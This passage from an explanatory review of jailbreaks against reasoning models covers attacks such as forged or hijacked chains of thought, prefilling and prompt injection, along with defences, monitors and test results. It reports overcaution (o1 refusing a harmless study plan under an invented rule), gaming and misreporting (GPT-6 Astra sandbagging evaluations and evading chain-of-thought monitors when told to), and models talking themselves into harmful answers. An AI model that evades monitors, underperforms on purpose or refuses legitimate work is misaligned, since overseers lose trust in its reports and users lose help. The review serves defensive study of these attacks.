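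More reasoning did not help against an automated attacker that could freely rephrase harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request. The model's answer then might not break any rule, but the grader still counted the attack as a success. That explanation is plausible for requests about information with both good and bad uses, but it also means we can't learn much from the test about clearly harmful requests.

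The OpenAI researchers also anticipated something like Chain-of-Thought Hijacking. At all but the lowest level of computation, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the median case. They called this "nerd sniping" and thought the model was getting stuck in unproductive loops. They warned that attackers could exploit it by drawing a model into work unrelated to the rules, and their automated attacker had sometimes found such a distraction by itself. So extra reasoning could help on average and still accompany failure in particular cases. The long reasoning may not fully explain those failures, since a confusing attack could both prolong the reasoning and cause the model to fail.

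In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 12 open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the chain of thought from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue. With longer chains, the share of prompt injection attacks that QwQ-32B resisted, in which outside text contains unwanted instructions, rose from about 35% to 75%. For prompt extraction, where a user tries to obtain a secret from the system instructions, it rose from around 60% to 80%. The prompts in both tests told the model explicitly what to ignore or protect, which gave it a clear rule to apply.

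The same models' refusal rates on harmful requests hardly changed with reasoning length. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every length. Wu and colleagues suggest that these requests are too ambiguous for more reasoning to settle. The requests contained no jailbreak, so the result doesn't contradict Zhao's finding about puzzles, but it doesn't support a general rule that longer chains weaken refusal.

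*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), presented at ICLR 2026, offers one explanation for these differences. It hypothesizes that extra computation helps more when the attacked input is made of parts that resemble the model's training data. A model that already resists attacks fairly well would therefore gain the most from reasoning. In experiments with models that take both images and text, the paper reports that one built on gpt-oss-20b gained little from more reasoning at first, but the same increase helped significantly after the researchers made its image-processing component more robust. This might explain why OpenAI's o1 models, which had learned safety rules through deliberative alignment, benefited more than many open-weight ones. But two of Wu's 12 models had additional safety training, and they did not improve noticeably on harmful requests either.

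### Harmful text inside the chain

The results so far concern the final answer. When Wu and colleagues examined the chain of thought instead, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. In prompt injection tests of one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of chains free of the attacker's content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%.

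The formula for repeated tries, applied to tokens, gives a bound that shows why. If each token has at least a probability p of introducing forbidden content, whatever came before it, the chance that some appears in a chain of L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 0.0001, the chance that a chain contains forbidden content is about 10% for 1,000 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This value of p is only an illustration, and the risk isn't constant in real chains. A model that has firmly decided to refuse may be much less likely to write anything harmful afterwards. Even so, a whole chain is always at least as likely to contain forbidden content as its opening section.

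The bound applies to text in the chain and doesn't measure how likely the answer is to be harmful. How much this distinction matters depends on the attack. If a secret or dangerous instructions appear in a visible chain, the attacker can read them even when the final answer is a refusal. In prompt injection, a stray instruction in the chain usually does no damage unless it changes the model's final output or action.

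Models that can call tools while they reason are an exception, because those calls have effects even if nobody sees the reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting open-weight models write tool calls inside their chains of thought. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of injection attempts that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87%.

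## What developers have done and how well it works

Hiding the chain of thought from users reduces the damage that harmful text in it can do and deprives attackers of text to imitate. It was the first defence that Kuo and colleagues recommended against H-CoT. Developers have since changed how they train reasoning models, and some have added classifiers that check requests and answers separately. The best-defended models now resist most automated jailbreaks. But companies mostly report results for jailbreaks in general, so it is hard to tell how well each defence works against attacks on the reasoning.

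### Hiding the chain of thought

Kuo and colleagues advised companies to hide the justification phase and any part of the execution phase that relates to safety policy. A passage explaining why a request fits the rules shows an attacker what the model will accept. They noticed that OpenAI had started doing something similar in the web version of o3-mini, which showed "None" in place of its reasoning for some dangerous requests. They welcomed the change but didn't measure its effect on their attack.

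Leading AI companies now hide their models' original reasoning, according to a research abstract that the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*. The motives given in the abstract are to limit information leaks and to protect intellectual property, since competitors can train their own models on the reasoning. Defence against jailbreaks is therefore at most part of the reason. Kuo and colleagues considered DeepSeek-R1's fully visible chain of thought a weakness.

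Hiding a model's chain of thought protects it only partly, because H-CoT can use text from a related model, as it did against o3-mini. Text from o1 also got DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to comply with the only two requests each model had refused in all five plain attempts. Hiding the chain should make little difference to Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which doesn't imitate it.

Hiding the chain of thought can also fail completely, so developers still need to keep dangerous material out of it. In August 2026, researchers reported that they could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Some of it contained hazardous information even though the visible answer was a refusal. The researchers disclosed the flaw before publishing.

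Hiding the full chain of thought hinders outsiders who have honest reasons to read it, while the company keeps full access. For example, outsiders couldn't tell from the summary why o1's displayed reasoning switched languages under attack. A user whose harmless request is refused because of an invented rule, as with the study plan that o1 refused, may have no way to see the mistake. People who test defences can count refusals, but they can't check whether the model recognised the attack or refused for some unrelated reason.

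### Training models to reason about safety

Training a model to reason well can undo its safety training even if nobody attacks it. Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach described this in October 2025 and called it self-jailbreaking. They studied models whose reasoning training covered only harmless subjects such as mathematics and code. These models often identified a request as harmful in their reasoning but then justified answering it, for instance by assuming that the user had a legitimate purpose. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data prevented most of the loss of safety.

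That remedy takes few resources, and it may help to explain why reasoning models from different developers varied so much on plain harmful requests. But it addresses excuses that the model itself generates, and a model that has stopped generating them might still act on one that someone else has written into its input.

A training method called RECAP, also from 2025, addresses this second problem. During reinforcement learning, the researchers start some of the model's chains of thought with flawed reasoning, which the model must override to reach a safe, helpful answer. They report that RECAP improves resistance to jailbreaks and reduces needless refusals, without weakening core reasoning ability or using more training compute than ordinary reinforcement learning.

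RECAP targets the reliance on earlier reasoning that H-CoT and CoT Forgery exploit. It also fits Ye and colleagues' suggestion that the leading closed models resist CoT Forgery because they rely less on their own reasoning. The researchers inferred this from the models' behavior, without knowing how the companies had trained them. A model that relies too little on its reasoning can't solve a long problem, because it keeps reconsidering every step.

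Models trained to resist some attacks often give in to others. Qwen3-8B learned to resist AutoRAN's familiar framings but gave in to most attacks that used new ones. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that its two prompt injection tests for GPT-5.2 couldn't measure how the model would handle new kinds of attack, because they used held-out portions of the training data.

Resistance to jailbreaks can also decline from one version to the next. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 did better than its predecessor, while the faster "instant" version did worse. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to a real regression on requests about illicit activity. Kuo and colleagues suspected that o1 became more permissive in early 2025 because of competition with DeepSeek-R1, but they had little evidence except the timing.

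OpenAI made robustness a larger part of training for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of messages and actions. OpenAI ran regression tests with jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, then attacked the model again with newer automated tools. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

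OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the time on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but we can't tell how much of it would carry over to attacks on the chain of thought. The robustness chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection, but none specifically on forged or diverted reasoning, and a long trajectory is different from a long chain of thought about a puzzle.

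Stricter training usually risks more refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI says that Astra improved on both safety and unnecessary refusals. Anthropic had more mixed results with Claude Sonnet 5. In cyber-related tests of Anthropic's coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better overall but did slightly worse on prefilled text, where someone else writes the start of the model's response. Prefilling is similar to forged reasoning, since both present someone else's text as the model's own.

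### Telling the model which text to trust

A warning in the system prompt would be the simplest defence against forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues tried one against CoT Forgery. The attack's success rate stayed at 96% in one comparison and fell by five percentage points in two others, from 97% to 92% and from 88% to 83%. Role confusion would explain the small effect. A model can act on a warning about forgeries only if it can distinguish them from its own reasoning, and it relies largely on style to do so.

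Kuo and colleagues proposed, but did not test, using software outside the model to separate any reasoning-like text from the core request and check the request by itself. The model would receive the extra text only if the request were safe. If the request were dangerous, the model would receive it alone and do its usual safety reasoning without interference from the extra text.

It looks well suited to H-CoT, because the original request accompanies the imitation reasoning. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking would be harder to handle, since the request forms part of the puzzle and the software may not be able to separate the two. Some users also paste in a worked solution or an old conversation for ordinary reasons, and the software would have to allow for that. For agents, the software would have to check every web page and file as well as the user's messages.

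A filter could instead paraphrase incoming text. This might remove much of the effect, since Ye and colleagues' forgeries mostly failed once rewritten in ordinary prose. But they did the rewriting to study the attack, and did not test whether paraphrasing would work against attackers who adapt to it. Paraphrasing would also damage code, quotations and other text where the exact wording matters.

### Classifiers around the model

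Unlike these proposals, classifiers are already in wide use. They are separate AI systems that read the input, the output or both and block what they classify as dangerous. A classifier doesn't continue the target model's reasoning, so forged reasoning is less likely to mislead it. One that reads the finished answer can also ignore how the attacker got the model to write it.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that detect and block dangerous or potentially dangerous uses in cybersecurity, and has published a list of the harms they are and are not meant to prevent. OpenAI combines trained refusals with system-level classifiers and later detection of abuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, calls its overall approach defence in depth, meaning that an attack has to get past several protections, so one can catch what another misses.

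SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risks, observed this when it tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards before the model's release in November 2026. An early version with the system-level classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biological screening, whereas earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused under the same conditions. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout. After the testers reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

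The classifiers had compensated for a serious gap in the model's own refusals, so someone who tested only the finished product would have missed it. The benchmark did not test attacks on reasoning, but it shows why a low success rate against a commercial service is weak evidence that the model's safety reasoning has improved.

An output check protects much better if it finishes before the answer appears, though this causes some delay. If a service hides a harmful answer only after displaying it, as DeepSeek's did, a user may already have saved the text.

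Classifiers also miss some harmful answers. Used as an output filter, LLaMA Guard would have let through 4% to 38% of the answers that Liang and colleagues obtained with AutoRAN. Some of those answers were probably harmless outlines, so the true miss rate may be lower. Also, the leading companies don't use LLaMA Guard.

The companies concentrate their strictest blocking on a few subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm, so legitimate researchers in those fields lose some help. These safeguards offer less protection on other subjects, including many of the requests in HarmBench, where more depends on the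 model's own refusals.

### Monitoring the reasoning and the refusal signal

Developers can also monitor what a model does between the request and the answer. OpenAI monitors the full trajectories of Astra and similar models inside the company, including their chains of thought. For customers, it has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools, which it says takes significant computing power. This monitoring is designed mainly to detect a model acting against its instructions rather than jailbreaks, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought could in principle also detect when an attack has redirected the reasoning.

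Such monitors depend on an informative chain of thought, and Astra's is less informative than Sol's. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes do the same with sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitors, so it shows that Astra can evade them but not how often it does so in normal use.

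Zhao and colleagues suggest defending against Chain-of-Thought Hijacking by monitoring the refusal signal in the model's activations, penalising dilution of that signal, or making the model keep attending to the harmful part of a prompt however long it reasons. They tested none of these ideas. An alarm that goes off whenever the refusal signal is weak would not work, because harmless requests also produce a weak signal. The monitor would need to detect that a strong signal had faded, but a well-disguised request might never produce a strong signal at all.

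The closest thing to a test of the attention idea is the earlier experiment with tool-using models, where repeating the original request just before the answer helped. The same step might help after a long puzzle and would take very little compute, but it would repeat the disguise along with the request.

Monitoring activations is practical on a large scale, at least for other purposes. OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to the safeguards around GPT-5.6. These detect signs of a dangerous subject, which may be easier than detecting that a model failed to refuse when it should have.

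Before publishing, Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI their prompts, code and logs. All four acknowledged receipt, and several developers were evaluating mitigations. The researchers expected blocking particular prompts to be insufficient because the attack can use many kinds of puzzle. Rerunning their 100 HarmBench requests on current models, with both the original puzzles and new ones, would show whether the companies had fixed the weakness or only blocked the original puzzles.

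### How well current models hold up

Broader tests show a wide gap between developers. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defines this as a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's software combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts.

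The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were each jailbroken for less than $300. An attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested cost $58. The estimates assume an attacker with little skill, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so a good result shows that a model meets a minimum standard but does not guarantee that it is secure. The announcement gives no separate figures for attacks on the chain of thought.

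*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) makes Fable 5 look less secure. It tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack, making hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful aims. Both models resisted most attacks, but the researchers concluded that the remaining weakness was larger than overall figures suggest. The two studies can both be right, because a model may fail on many individual requests even if it has no one flaw that an attacker can reuse across a whole domain.

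In the second study, three judge models checked every apparent success by majority vote. This removes many false positives but can't recover successes that the first judge missed, so it tends to lower the measured success rate.

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A shared scale would help with attacks on reasoning too, since a vague outline matters much less than working instructions.

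### Open-weight models

A developer can patch a hosted model or put new classifiers around it, but can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Those copies have only the protections built in during training, unless the person running the model adds more.

In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request, but three different attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks did not make its answers useless. One of the attacks was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged.

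These attacks acted through the user's prompt, the system message or the start of the response. None is described as altering the chain of thought. One attack, which succeeded 99.6% of the time, is similar to CoT Forgery because it made the model appear to have already judged the request safe, but it put that judgement in the response.

FAR.AI got a similar result in November with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model from another Chinese developer. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% of them when the testers wrote the opening of its answer. Near-perfect refusal of direct requests is therefore poor evidence that a model can resist attack. This attack also targeted the answer, so it doesn't show how either model would respond to forged or diverted reasoning.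 A company that hosts a model can stop customers from writing any of the model's output, but people who run the weights themselves can write both the opening of the answer and the chain of thought.
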